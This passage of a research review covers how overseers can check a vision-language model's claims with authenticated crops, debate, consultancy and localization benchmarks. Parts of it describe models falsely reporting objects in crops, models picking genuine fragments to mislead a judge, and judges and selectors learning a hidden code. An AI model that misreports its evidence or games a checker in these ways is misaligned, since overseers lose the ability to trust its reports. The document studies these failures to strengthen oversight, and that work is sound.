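Here k is a secret key made for this one photograph, H is a hash function, and the bars join the items into one message. The camera also uses its permanent key to sign the photograph's width and height, along with the public key that matches k. Anyone can crop the photograph by adding up the signatures of the blocks they keep. The sum is one short signature, however large the crop. The person who crops doesn't need a secret key, so the overseer doesn't need to trust them.

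The crop's edges have to follow the blocks, so the red mug's crop would grow slightly, to 104 by 128 pixels. A valid signature verifies the pixels and also shows that they fill columns 51 to 63 and rows 38 to 53 of a photograph 125 blocks wide and 100 high. The overseer therefore learns where the mug was without receiving the rest of the photograph.

Resizing or recompressing the crop still invalidates the signature. Perazzo and colleagues' prototype also has a security level of about 80 bits, well below the 128 bits that designers now usually aim for.

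### Proving a crop without showing the original

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a crop came from a signed original while keeping the rest of the original secret. They could help an overseer who isn't allowed to have the full image, for example because it shows other people's faces. Unlike croppable signatures, they can also cover edits such as resizing. In 2022, Kang and colleagues could prove edits to 1280 by 720 images on ordinary hardware for as little as $0.48, and checking a proof took as little as 5.6 milliseconds.

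Proofs for larger images have since become practical, but each system has different trade-offs. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, compared their system with three others, including *VIMz* (2025), on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. The table gives the results for cropping by half an image of about one million pixels, close to the size of the kitchen photograph. HyperVerITAS and VerITAS each have several versions, and the table shows the fastest of each.

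| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 7 seconds | 3.7 GB | 2.5 seconds | 85 MB |
| VerITAS | 47 seconds | 19.0 GB | 2.8 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 60 seconds | 3.1 GB | 9.8 seconds | 4 KB |
| VIMz | 294 seconds | 1.6 GB | 0.1 seconds | 10 KB |

For an image of 33 million pixels, HyperVerITAS took just under seven minutes to produce a 363 MB proof. VIMz took nearly two hours, but its proof was only 11 KB and took half a second to check. VerITAS ran out of memory on images larger than about 4 million pixels. Whoever has to make the proofs would prefer HyperVerITAS for its speed, but VIMz would be better for an overseer who checks many crops.

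All these methods require the overseer to trust the camera or server that signed the original. They also don't show that a crop is representative, so someone can still mislead an overseer with a carefully chosen piece of a genuine photograph.

### What magnification gains

A crop can show details that a checker would miss in the whole image. Suppose the camera took the kitchen photograph at 4,000 by 3,200 pixels and software shrank it to 1,000 by 800 before the model received it. Lettering on the mug that was 24 pixels high would then be 6 pixels high. A crop from the original would show the lettering at its full 24 pixels. Enlarging a crop of the shrunken copy can't restore the lost detail, although it may help a model by spreading the remaining detail over more patches.

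In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small and now fairly old model, to crop and zoom while it answers questions. They called the result FaithTwI. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 90.1% on V\*, which tests finding small objects, and from 67.9% to 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, which uses very large images. Without the cropping tool, the trained model still scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, so the crops added 5.8 points and the rest of the gain came from the training. A version trained from the newer Qwen3.5-4B reached 84.5% on the same test.

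Earlier models gained much less. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, which cropped the image on more than 94% of questions. Having the tool raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. *ViRA* (2026) describes similar findings from other audits, in which the returned crops often made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models were reading their crops by secretly replacing the first one. Some replacements contained the object the question was about, and others were random pieces of the image without it. The table shows how often each model described the replacement wrongly.

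| Model | Claimed to see the object in a crop without it | Failed to see the object in a crop that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the object as visible almost regardless of what the crop showed, while CodeV usually reported it as not visible. FaithTwI did far better, but it was less reliable with crops it had selected itself. When those crops missed the object, it still reported the object as visible 18.2% of the time.

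Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on questions that a model can answer without zooming, because the model is rewarded for a correct answer even if it ignores the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions where the right crop made the current version of the model more accurate. They also began the training with 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed a model recovering from a bad crop. Without those examples, the rate of false claims rose to 96.3%.

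A crop in a model's answer shows where the model zoomed in, but not that the answer depends on what was there. If the model writes "I zoomed in and saw a red mug", the overseer needs someone other than the model to look at the crop. The overseer can also use the researchers' test, replacing the crop with a piece of bare wall to see whether the model still reports a mug.

### When a checker can't make out the detail

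A common way to test whether a checker is looking at the crop is to edit the image so that a false claim becomes true, then see whether the checker's verdict changes. Suppose a model claims that the red mug is chipped, and the checker correctly rejects the claim. The overseer's tool then paints a small chip on the rim. If the checker still rejects the claim, it may be ignoring the image, or it may be looking carefully but unable to make out such a small chip.

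*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* names this problem the perceptibility confound. The score it examines is

$$\text{grounding score}=\Delta_{\text{flip}}-\Delta_{\text{null}}$$

where Δ<sub>flip</sub> is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that makes the claim true, and Δ<sub>null</sub> is the share that change after a harmless edit. A checker that never looks scores 0, and so does one that looks but can't resolve any of the edits. Unless the edit makes the detail easier to read than it was, the score can only understate how well a checker reads images. The main danger is therefore that an overseer discards a good checker.

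The paper recommends adding a test on the unedited image. The checker scores two descriptions, one correct and one with an error that only the image can reveal, such as the wrong color for the mug. A checker that ignores the image should prefer the correct description no more than half the time. The researchers ran both tests on nine checker models with four sets of questions. In 6 of the 36 combinations, the model had a grounding score below 0.20 but preferred the correct description more than half the time. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision caught every error on 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0.

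Together, the two results also give an estimate of how often a judge misses an edit to a detail it could read before. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, preferred the correct description 87% of the time and had a grounding score of 0.70. About 0.03 of the 0.17 difference came from verdicts that changed after harmless edits, and the remaining 0.14 is the estimated rate of missed edits.

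Magnifying the rim should make a chip easier to see, but a bigger difference doesn't always change a verdict. When the researchers altered the value of a bar in a chart by different amounts, larger alterations didn't steadily change more verdicts for three of the four judges they tested. An overseer should therefore test a checker on crops of mugs known to be chipped or intact, at the magnification it will use for real claims. If the checker can't tell them apart, its report that no chip is visible is very weak evidence that the mug is intact.

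### What the crop leaves out

A crop loses scale, especially if a tool enlarges every crop to the same size. A doll's cup 20 pixels high and a mug 120 pixels high can then look alike. A crop also loses the object's position and neighbors, as Mundra and colleagues found with their crowded scenes. It doesn't show what else the kitchen contains or lacks.

This can make a true claim look false, as with the mug behind the kettle. Suppose the model's box covers only the largest visible piece of the mug, from (620, 320) to (680, 410). The crop shows a curved white rim and a smooth white side but no handle, so the object could just as well be a bowl. If a checker has to name the object, they might say "bowl", and the overseer would reject a true claim, while a checker who already knows the claim is about a mug might agree too easily.

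Adding a margin of 50 pixels on every side of the tight crop makes it 160 by 190 pixels. The checker can now see that the kettle hides part of the object, and that a mug handle is visible through the gap between the kettle's body and handle. Because the wider crop also contains the kettle, the tool should draw a thin outline around the object in question. It can leave the tight crop unmarked so that the line doesn't cover any detail.

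A thumbnail of the whole photograph shows the position and scale that a crop leaves out. At 250 by 200 pixels, it would show the white object on the counter to the right of the red mug, and nearly as tall as the mug. The visible part of the object would be only 15 pixels wide, too small for the checker to make out the handle, so the thumbnail can't replace the crops. The tool should mark each crop's location on the thumbnail.

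If the handle stuck out on the far side of the kettle instead, a second crop could show it, so the first wouldn't need a very wide margin. The overseer would need the coordinates of both crops, because the handle might belong to a third mug. A second crop can also help the overseer judge scale if it shows the red mug at the same magnification.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar combination when they had a model write questions about small objects. They gave the model a tight crop of the object, a crop that included its surroundings and a shrunken copy of the whole image, so that it could describe where the object was and distinguish it from others. For the half-hidden mug, those three pictures would contain a total of 85,800 pixels, about 11% as many as the photograph.

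## Can a judge be misled by true fragments chosen by someone else?

Suppose the bunch of grapes in the kitchen photograph has 20 visible grapes, 14 purple and 6 green. A model outputs the false claim that the grapes are mostly green, with genuine crops of four green ones as evidence.

How strongly the four crops support the claim depends on who chose them. If the overseer's tool picked four grapes at random, all four would be green about 0.3% of the time in this bunch and about 21% of the time in a bunch with 14 green grapes, so four green crops would be about 67 times as likely if the claim were true. But a model choosing crops to convince the overseer can find four green grapes in either bunch, so its crops are no evidence of which color is more common.

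Judges that read text also have trouble with selective evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives fact-checking language models a separate verdict, "conflicting", for claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. The models too rarely chose verdicts that neither support nor refute a claim. The omission can also be deliberate. *Debate with Images* describes a benchmark of situations in which a model may notice an important visual fact and hide it. It proposes detecting this by having several models debate, on the theory that an opponent has a reason to reveal the hidden fact.

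### Six pixels of a digit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested what happens when two opponents choose the fragments a judge sees. They used MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. Then two software agents that could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, three each, which they could choose but not alter. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both had to name their digit before the first move, and the judge picked whichever of the two it rated higher. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random and 85.2% of the time when the agents chose them.

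Part of this gain arose because the judge chose between only two digits in the debate, but among all ten when the pixels were random. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits. The honest agent then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In the six-pixel game, about half of the improvement therefore came from the choice of pixels, even though a liar chose three of them, and the other half came from making the liar commit to one digit. An overseer can apply the same rule with little effort by having each model state its exact claim before it offers any crops.

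Having the last move also helped. In the four-pixel game without a commitment, the honest agent won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge would often accept that a 5 was an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because the agents could reveal only non-black pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke, and the agents weren't allowed to reveal one. An overseer who accepts only crops that contain an object would create the same weakness. If a model claims that there is a third mug to the left of the red one, an opponent needs to be able to answer with a crop of bare counter.

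### A cat, a dog and one pixel each

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player can also reveal one pixel, which the website guarantees is genuine.

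In their example, Alice truthfully says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Most statements about color don't require revealing a pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so the judge can treat his silence as agreement.

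OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win informal games. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to make the game fairer for the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed, consistent lie. A model might not have that difficulty, so these games are weak evidence about debates between models.

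A single pixel also shows only a color, not what the color represents. One person who played several rounds found it almost impossible to establish that whiskers were present, since a light pixel could equally be white fur or a reflection. The shape of a pupil was easier to establish, because a tall rectangular pupil and a square one would produce different colors at particular pixels.

The rectangles in this game are bounding boxes that the judge can't check against the image, and the pixel is a tiny crop that the judge can trust. An overseer with a cropping tool could see much more than one pixel, and a crop of the cat's cheek would show whether it has whiskers. Dividing the work as the game does would still be useful, because two models can exchange boxes and descriptions and the tool has to fetch a crop only where they disagree. The crop must be authentic, though. As Irving and colleagues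 put it, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Crops from an opponent wouldn't settle the claim about the grapes by themselves. Crops of four green grapes and four purple ones show that the bunch is mixed, but not which color is more common. Irving and colleagues describe a method for checking counts that would work here, using prime numbers as their example. The first model gives the number of green grapes in each half of the bunch. If its total is wrong, at least one of those two numbers is wrong, and the opponent identifies which. The first model then divides that half in the same way. After at most five divisions, the models' answers differ on a single grape, and one crop shows which answer is right. The method requires an opponent that can count the grapes correctly, and both models must use the same location for each grape.

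### Four cells out of 36

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels. It didn't test the case where one agent chooses all the pixels, which is usual when a model supplies evidence for its own answer. Researchers call this consultancy, and a follow-up experiment in August 2026 compared it with debate.

The follow-up used three sets of small images, one of digits, one of clothing, and one of animals and vehicles. Each set had ten classes. The follow-up also used a version of each set altered to remove the simplest statistical differences between classes. Software divided every image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. The judge was again a small neural network trained on random selections. It was frozen, so it didn't learn from the agents' choices.

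In consultancy, an agent sees the whole image and names the class it can best persuade the judge to accept, whether or not that class is correct. It reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in that class. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence.

The researchers varied the agents' capability by making them choose at random from a longer or shorter list of their best moves. At the lowest capability, the agent picks cells at random and names the class that the judge favors on average over all 58,905 possible selections. At full capability, the agent always makes its best move. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent named the true class.

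| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full capability | Debate, full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Under consultancy, a more capable agent named the true class less often on every set, by about 3 to 23 points. Every cell it revealed was genuine, but it chose the cells that made the judge most confident, and these sometimes supported a false class better than any selection supported the true one. On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy under consultancy first rose as the agent became more selective, then fell. An overseer who tests a checker with crops from a weak model may therefore find that selection helps, and wrongly expect the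 same with a stronger model.

Debate prevented most of this damage but added little beyond that. Even at its best capability level, it beat random cells by less than 1 point on four sets and by 2.9 points at most. Better evidence existed. Someone who knew the answer a network gave from the whole image could nearly always find four cells that led the judge to the same answer. On the unaltered animals and vehicles, choosing cells this way would have made the judge right 70% of the time.

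The random baseline is stronger than it sounds, because it averages the judge's opinion over every possible selection. The judge recognized only 61% of the digits from a single random selection. The baseline also benefits from the images used, because a digit fills most of its picture and so many of the cells contain part of it. A chip on the red mug's rim would be missing from nearly every random crop of the kitchen photograph, and averaging over those crops would tell us almost nothing about it. Results on these small images therefore can't show how much a capable model's choice of crop helps when the evidence is in one place.

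### A judge that expects selection

A frozen judge treats chosen cells as if they were random. The follow-up also trained judges on the cells the agents chose, with the true class as the correct answer, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. When the judge knew which class the agent had named, the agent was right about 94% of the time on digits under consultancy and 88% to 94% under different versions of debate. On the altered clothing images, the figures were about 75% for consultancy and 65% to 76% for debate.

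These judges had learned to accept the agent's claim almost every time. That worked because they had also learned to rate false claims lower when the cells showed they were false, so the agent usually did better by naming the true class. The frozen judge's results therefore exaggerate the need for an opponent, at least for a judge that can learn how its evidence was selected. However, the trained judges faced an easier test in one respect, because their consultants searched only 1,296 random selections per image, about 2% of the total, while the agents facing the frozen judge searched them all.

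Debates about text have gone differently. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes an untrained judge that believed a lone advocate about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained a better judge, stronger advocates still made it significantly more accurate only under debate. The difference may be that arguments can supply some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do itself, which four cells without any words can't.

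A judge trained together with the model that selects its evidence can also learn to treat the selections as a code, and its accuracy won't reveal this. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the risk with pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. The selector could show the judge a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The judge would learn this code and always be right, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island. Similarly, a checker could learn to accept a crop of bare counter as proof of a mug.

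The remedy is to add a second selector that tries to make the judge name the wrong class. The judge doesn't know which selector chose a fragment, and it can answer "Don't know". A code in which sky stands for some other class then fails, because the second selector can show a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. To identify a boat, the honest selector has to find something that only boats have, such as a hull.

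Wäldchen and colleagues prove that two measurable error rates limit how uninformative the fragments can be. Let ε<sub>c</sub> be the rate at which the honest selector fails to get the right answer from the judge, and ε<sub>s</sub> the rate at which the dishonest one gets a wrong answer. Precision here means the average chance that another image containing the same fragment belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

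$$\text{precision}\geq 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+k\,\epsilon_s}$$

The factor k grows if the dishonest selector is worse at searching than the honest one, or if misleading fragments are concentrated in a few images, where they cause few errors. If both error rates are 5%, the guaranteed minimum precision is 0.90 when k is 1 and 0.71 when k is 6. k is the guarantee's weak point because Wäldchen and colleagues had no way to confirm that it is small for a given set of images.

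An ordinary debate doesn't give this guarantee, because the judge sees fragments from both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a case in which the judge and the honest debater communicate perfectly through uninformative fragments, whatever the opponent adds. An overseer should therefore also test a checker on misleading crops shown by themselves, and accept "Don't know" as a good answer.

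### A judge that only reads

In all these image experiments, the judge received at least a few genuine pixels, but Adhikari and Lapata used a text-only judge, a model with 32 billion parameters. The debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Whenever two of them gave different answers to a question about an image, each defended its own answer for two rounds. For comparison, the judge also questioned one model at a time, which acted as a consultant. The table shows percentage accuracy on the questions the models disagreed about.

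| Model | Its own answers | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

The large gains for the Molmo models partly reflect the strength of their opponents, since a judge can improve on a weak model by siding with a stronger one. The last row is a harder test. A judge who always sided with Qwen2.5-VL in its disagreements would have been right 55.0% of the time, so the debates added 5.5 points. Debate beat consultancy with the same model by only 0.6 points. For the other three models, consultancy was considerably worse than debate, because the models convinced the judge much more often than they were right.

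The judge received the debate and a detailed description of the image from each debater. Under its instructions, it had to rate each statement for relevance, plausibility and credibility, and check whether the statement agreed with the same debater's description. These checks can expose a debater that contradicts itself, but not one that invents a description and stays consistent with it. The judge also had to treat detail as a sign of credibility, which could favor detailed inventions like those in the *Mirage* experiments.

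Adhikari and Lapata mention pointing as a way for the Molmo models to give the judge evidence. But the judge had neither the image nor a tool that could open it, so it received any coordinates as text and couldn't check them against the image. The paper also doesn't compare debates with and without points. The Molmo models' gains therefore don't show that points help a judge.

A lookup would have helped in one of the paper's examples, in which two Molmo models argued over a map of hospital beds in the United States. In the first round, one debater described Georgia as darker than New Jersey, and the other described the reverse. In the second round, they swapped positions. A judge that only reads the arguments can tell that both debaters are unreliable, but not which state is darker. With a point on each state and a tool that returned the color at those points, the judge could have settled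 the question without further argument.

In earlier debates about hidden passages of text, the debaters could quote from them to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate can beat consultancy in that setting, and that later work found smaller gains on other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including questions about images. For an image, the nearest equivalent of a quotation is a crop, but a text-only judge would need a recognizer independent of the debaters to describe it.

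## How accurately do models localize in each format?

Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 62.8 out of 100 for its boxes and 82.2 for its points on one set of everyday photographs. Most of the difference comes from how researchers score the two formats, rather than from the model being better at pointing.

The same localization error can score differently depending on the format. Suppose a model places everything 35 pixels too far to the left. Its point for the red mug, aimed at the center, lands at (415, 360), which is probably still on the mug, so the point counts as fully correct. Its box has an IoU of 65/135, or 0.48, so under the usual rule it counts as completely wrong. Its mask overlaps the true mask by roughly as much, so a benchmark that averages IoU would give it about half credit.

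Thin objects can be easier to localize with a box than with a point. If a cable 6 pixels thick hangs diagonally across the photograph, a box can be several pixels off on every side and still easily count as correct, but a point misses the cable if it lands 4 pixels from its center line.

*Point-It-Out* uses a normalized IoU to try to make the comparison fairer. Without some correction, a box scores lower because of its shape whenever the reference is a mask. A perfect box around the red mug covers 12,000 pixels, but only 9,600 of them belong to the mug, so its IoU with the true mask is 0.8. One way to normalize is to divide by 0.8, which gives the perfect box a score of 1.

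This correction can give a box that cuts off part of an object a higher score than one that contains all of it. Suppose the mug's handle covers 900 pixels and sits in a strip 25 pixels wide at one side of the box. A box that leaves out the strip covers 9,000 pixels, 8,700 of them mug, and has an IoU of 0.88 with the mask. After normalization it scores 1.1, more than the box that contains the whole mug. The correction also doesn't help with points, which have no area to compare.

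### Pointing at what a request describes

Point-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, has 982 image-request pairs in five categories of about 200 each. It uses the strict rule, so an answer with the wrong number of points fails. The table gives the success rates that Clark and colleagues listed in March 2026 for people, their own MolmoPoint-8B and a Google model designed for robots.

| Category | People | MolmoPoint-8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
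|---|---|---|---|
| Where to hold or use something | 92.3 | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| Spatial relations | 83.6 | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Reasoning | 87.8 | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Relative to a marked point | 86.3 | 39.0 | 67.5 |
| Counting | 95.6 | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| Average | 89.1 | 70.7 | 67.1 |

MolmoPoint-8B had the highest average of any model on the list, but it did badly on requests that referred to a point already marked on the image. Such a request might be to point to the mug to the left of a dot on the kettle. Without this category, the model would average 78.6% and people 89.8%, so the category accounts for a large part of the gap between them. The Google model did almost as well on these requests as on anything else, so they aren't beyond models in general. MolmoPoint-8B's weakness matters to an overseer who wants to ask follow-up questions about a mark, such as what lies just to the right of it.

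These scores predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and general models have since become much better at pointing. RefSpatial tests whether a model can point to an object, or to a free spot where something could go, from a description of its position. In Yu and colleagues' tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% for objects and 24.2% for free spots. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0% and 85.9%. It also did better than the small specialist models on these tests, but on RoboSpatial, another test of spatial pointing, it scored 65.7%, below the specialist GroundAnything at 72.1%.

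Progress on screenshots has been just as large. In ScreenSpot-Pro, models must locate controls, often tiny ones, on high-resolution screens from professional software. The version of MolmoPoint that Clark and colleagues trained for screens scored 61.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.2% in Yu and colleagues' tests. For a reviewer checking screenshots, a point from a current general model is therefore likely to be on the right button if that button is in the image.

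### Boxes, loosely and strictly

LocateAnything, GroundAnything and PinGround, all published between May and November 2026, provide most of the recent evidence on boxes. They use many of the same datasets. COCO contains everyday photographs of common objects. Dense200 has 200 images packed with objects. In RefCOCOg, the model must locate the one object that a phrase describes.

GroundAnything comes in two versions. The sequential version writes its coordinates one after another, and the parallel version fills in many at once. The table shows F1 scores that Yu and colleagues measured. For GroundAnything, which is their own model, it shows the sequential version. "Loose" means that a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count, and "strict" means 0.95.

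| Model | COCO, loose | COCO, strict | Dense200, loose | Dense200, strict | RefCOCOg, loose | RefCOCOg, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.8 | 26.1 | 86.8 | 12.6 | 92.1 | 35.9 |
| GroundAnything | 81.5 | 23.9 | 91.6 | 28.1 | 94.1 | 51.5 |
| LocateAnything | 77.6 | 27.6 | 60.6 | 22.2 | 88.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.8 | 24.7 | 40.4 | 7.9 | 91.6 | 48.5 |

The four models are nearly equal on everyday photographs. In crowded scenes they differ greatly, and the loose and strict scores rank them differently. GPT-6 Astra finds far more of the objects than LocateAnything, but LocateAnything places more boxes almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the better choice for checking a claim that a crowded shelf holds a red mug, though LocateAnything could be better if the claim depends on where the mug's edge is.

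The strict scores are low because an IoU threshold of 0.95 leaves almost no room for error. A box with the right size and vertical position can be off horizontally by at most 1/39 of its width, which is 2.6 pixels for the red mug and half a pixel for an object 20 pixels wide. On VisDrone, a set of aerial photographs full of tiny vehicles and people, GPT-6 Astra's F1 falls from 65.2 at the loose threshold to 2.7 at the strict one, and GroundAnything's falls from 63.0 to 3.4. Both models still locate most of these objects well enough for a checker to see them.

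People would do poorly by the strict rule too. The volunteers in *BEAR* drew boxes with an average IoU of 0.83, so most of their boxes probably fell short of 0.95. Above a certain IoU threshold, a score partly measures how closely a model imitates the habits of a dataset's annotators, such as how much of a blurred edge they include.

This is a reason to doubt one very high result. The parallel version of GroundAnything has a strict F1 of 88.6 on RefCOCOg, against 51.5 for the sequential version, although its strict score on COCO is slightly lower than the sequential version's. When Li and colleagues ran the released parallel version on RefCOCOg, it got a loose F1 of 99.6 for boxes but only 74.2 for points. A model that finds the right object that reliably should also score higher on points. One possible explanation is that the training data included the RefCOCOg answers. Outsiders can't check,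 because the developers haven't released that data.

Li and colleagues added PinGround, a method for requesting boxes, to three existing models. Software queries the model about a grid of 100 positions, and the model returns the matching object nearest to each position, or none. Where the model finds an object, the software repeats the process with a finer grid. The answers don't depend on one another, so the model can produce them in parallel.

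The method slightly reduces accuracy. The table compares GroundAnything with PinGround to the same model trained on the same examples but listing its boxes in order. Both columns show F1 at the loose threshold.

| Images | With PinGround | Boxes listed in order |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 78.3 | 80.9 |
| Dense200 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| RefCOCOg | 91.4 | 93.9 |

In return, PinGround was almost 22 times faster on Dense200. Averaged over twelve datasets and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the scores were 64.5 and 65.6, so the method doesn't seem to make the boxes much less precise.

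### How often is a reported mark right?

F1 also penalizes a model for objects it missed. An overseer deciding whether to believe a single box should care more about precision, the share of reported marks that are right.

On COCO, 77% of GPT-6 Astra's boxes and 78% of its points matched a labeled object at the loose threshold. For GroundAnything, the figures were 81% and 85%. Roughly one mark in five therefore had no match in the reference labels. The true error rate is probably lower, because annotators miss objects. A model that boxes a real mug in the background loses precision if nobody labeled it.

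The scores may also be too high because Li and colleagues asked only about categories that each image contained. A request for a mug always came with a photograph that had at least one mug in it. An overseer doesn't have that guarantee, and the precision of a model's marks could be much lower on claims about things that may not be there.

### One model, two formats

The best way to compare two formats is to have the same model mark the same objects in both. Yu and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The first column of scores in the table is F1 averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the figure that papers on boxes usually put first. LVIS is a set of photographs with a much longer list of objects, including rare ones.

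| Images | Boxes, average over thresholds | Boxes, loose | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 62.8 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| LVIS | 55.0 | 72.6 | 77.1 |
| Dense200 | 65.0 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| VisDrone | 37.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| RefCOCOg | 75.0 | 92.1 | 87.8 |

GPT-6 Astra finds objects about equally well with points and boxes. At the loose threshold, the two scores never differ by more than 5 points, and on RefCOCOg the boxes do better. The box scores in the last column are 13 to 29 points lower than the point scores in the first, but nearly all of that gap comes from the stricter thresholds included in the box average.

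The small differences that remain also partly reflect how the answers were scored. Yu and colleagues counted a point as correct if it fell inside a mask of the object, and they made the masks by giving the true boxes to SAM. If SAM left out part of an object, a point on that part counted as a miss. This error doesn't affect the box scores.

LocateAnything is an example of how much a model's scores can depend on who measures them. Three teams have published its results in both formats, including its developers, Wang and colleagues. All the box scores below use the loose threshold. HumanRef is a dataset of descriptions of people.

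| Scored by | Format | COCO | Dense200 | HumanRef | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Boxes | 70.1 | 74.0 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Points | 83.9 | 87.6 | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Boxes | 77.6 | 60.6 | – | 88.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Points | 73.8 | 78.1 | – | 75.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Boxes | 79.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Points | 72.8 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 76.3 |

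The developers report that LocateAnything scores higher with points than with boxes on all four datasets, with a gap of almost 14 points on COCO. The other two teams found that it scores higher with boxes on COCO and RefCOCOg. All three teams report nearly the same box score on RefCOCOg, so their disagreement there is about the point scores.

Different scoring rules probably explain some of this. Wang and colleagues counted a point as correct if it fell in the true mask or the true box, but didn't say which they used for each dataset. The other teams required it to fall in the mask, except in a few cases where Li and colleagues had no mask. Accepting any point in the box would raise scores most for objects that leave much of their box empty. But Li and colleagues used the scoring program that the LocateAnything team released, so the rule may not be the full explanation.

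For boxes on COCO, the averaging method may matter more. The released software has one program that averages over categories, so that toasters count as much as people, and another that averages over images. Li and colleagues averaged over images throughout. Scores also vary between runs because LocateAnything samples its answers. Three runs of a version that Li and colleagues trained further scored 84.2, 82.6 and 81.5 on Dense200.

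In the independent scores, LocateAnything consistently does better with points in crowded scenes and with boxes when finding a described object. An overseer would be unwise to conclude more than that from the table.

### The same boxes, scored as points

PinGround makes it easier to separate the effect of the metric from the model's skill. It can only answer with boxes, so Li and colleagues tested it on pointing by using the center of each box as its point. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so any difference in score comes from the conversion and the scoring rule. The table compares the results of applying PinGround to GroundAnything with those of the original GroundAnything, which outputs its own points. Box scores again use the loose threshold.

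| Images | PinGround, boxes | PinGround, centers of boxes | GroundAnything, boxes | GroundAnything, own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 78.5 | 68.8 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Dense200 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 89.9 |
| VisDrone | 53.3 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| HumanRef | 87.9 | 75.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 91.4 | 71.2 | 94.3 | 88.7 |

(The PinGround and GroundAnything box scores on COCO, Dense200 and VisDrone differ slightly from those given earlier because here a box has to match an object of its own category.)

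PinGround scores 6 points higher on VisDrone when its boxes are replaced by their center points. When a vehicle is only a few pixels wide, a slightly shifted box can fail even though its center still lands on the vehicle. On RefCOCOg, PinGround scores 20 points lower, because the center of a good box around a chair or a half-hidden person often falls on something else. Point scoring is therefore more lenient than loose box scoring for tiny objects and harsher for sprawling or partly covered ones. On Dense200, the two effects nearly cancel out. The comparison is slightly rough because Li and colleagues used different image samples for boxes and points on some datasets.

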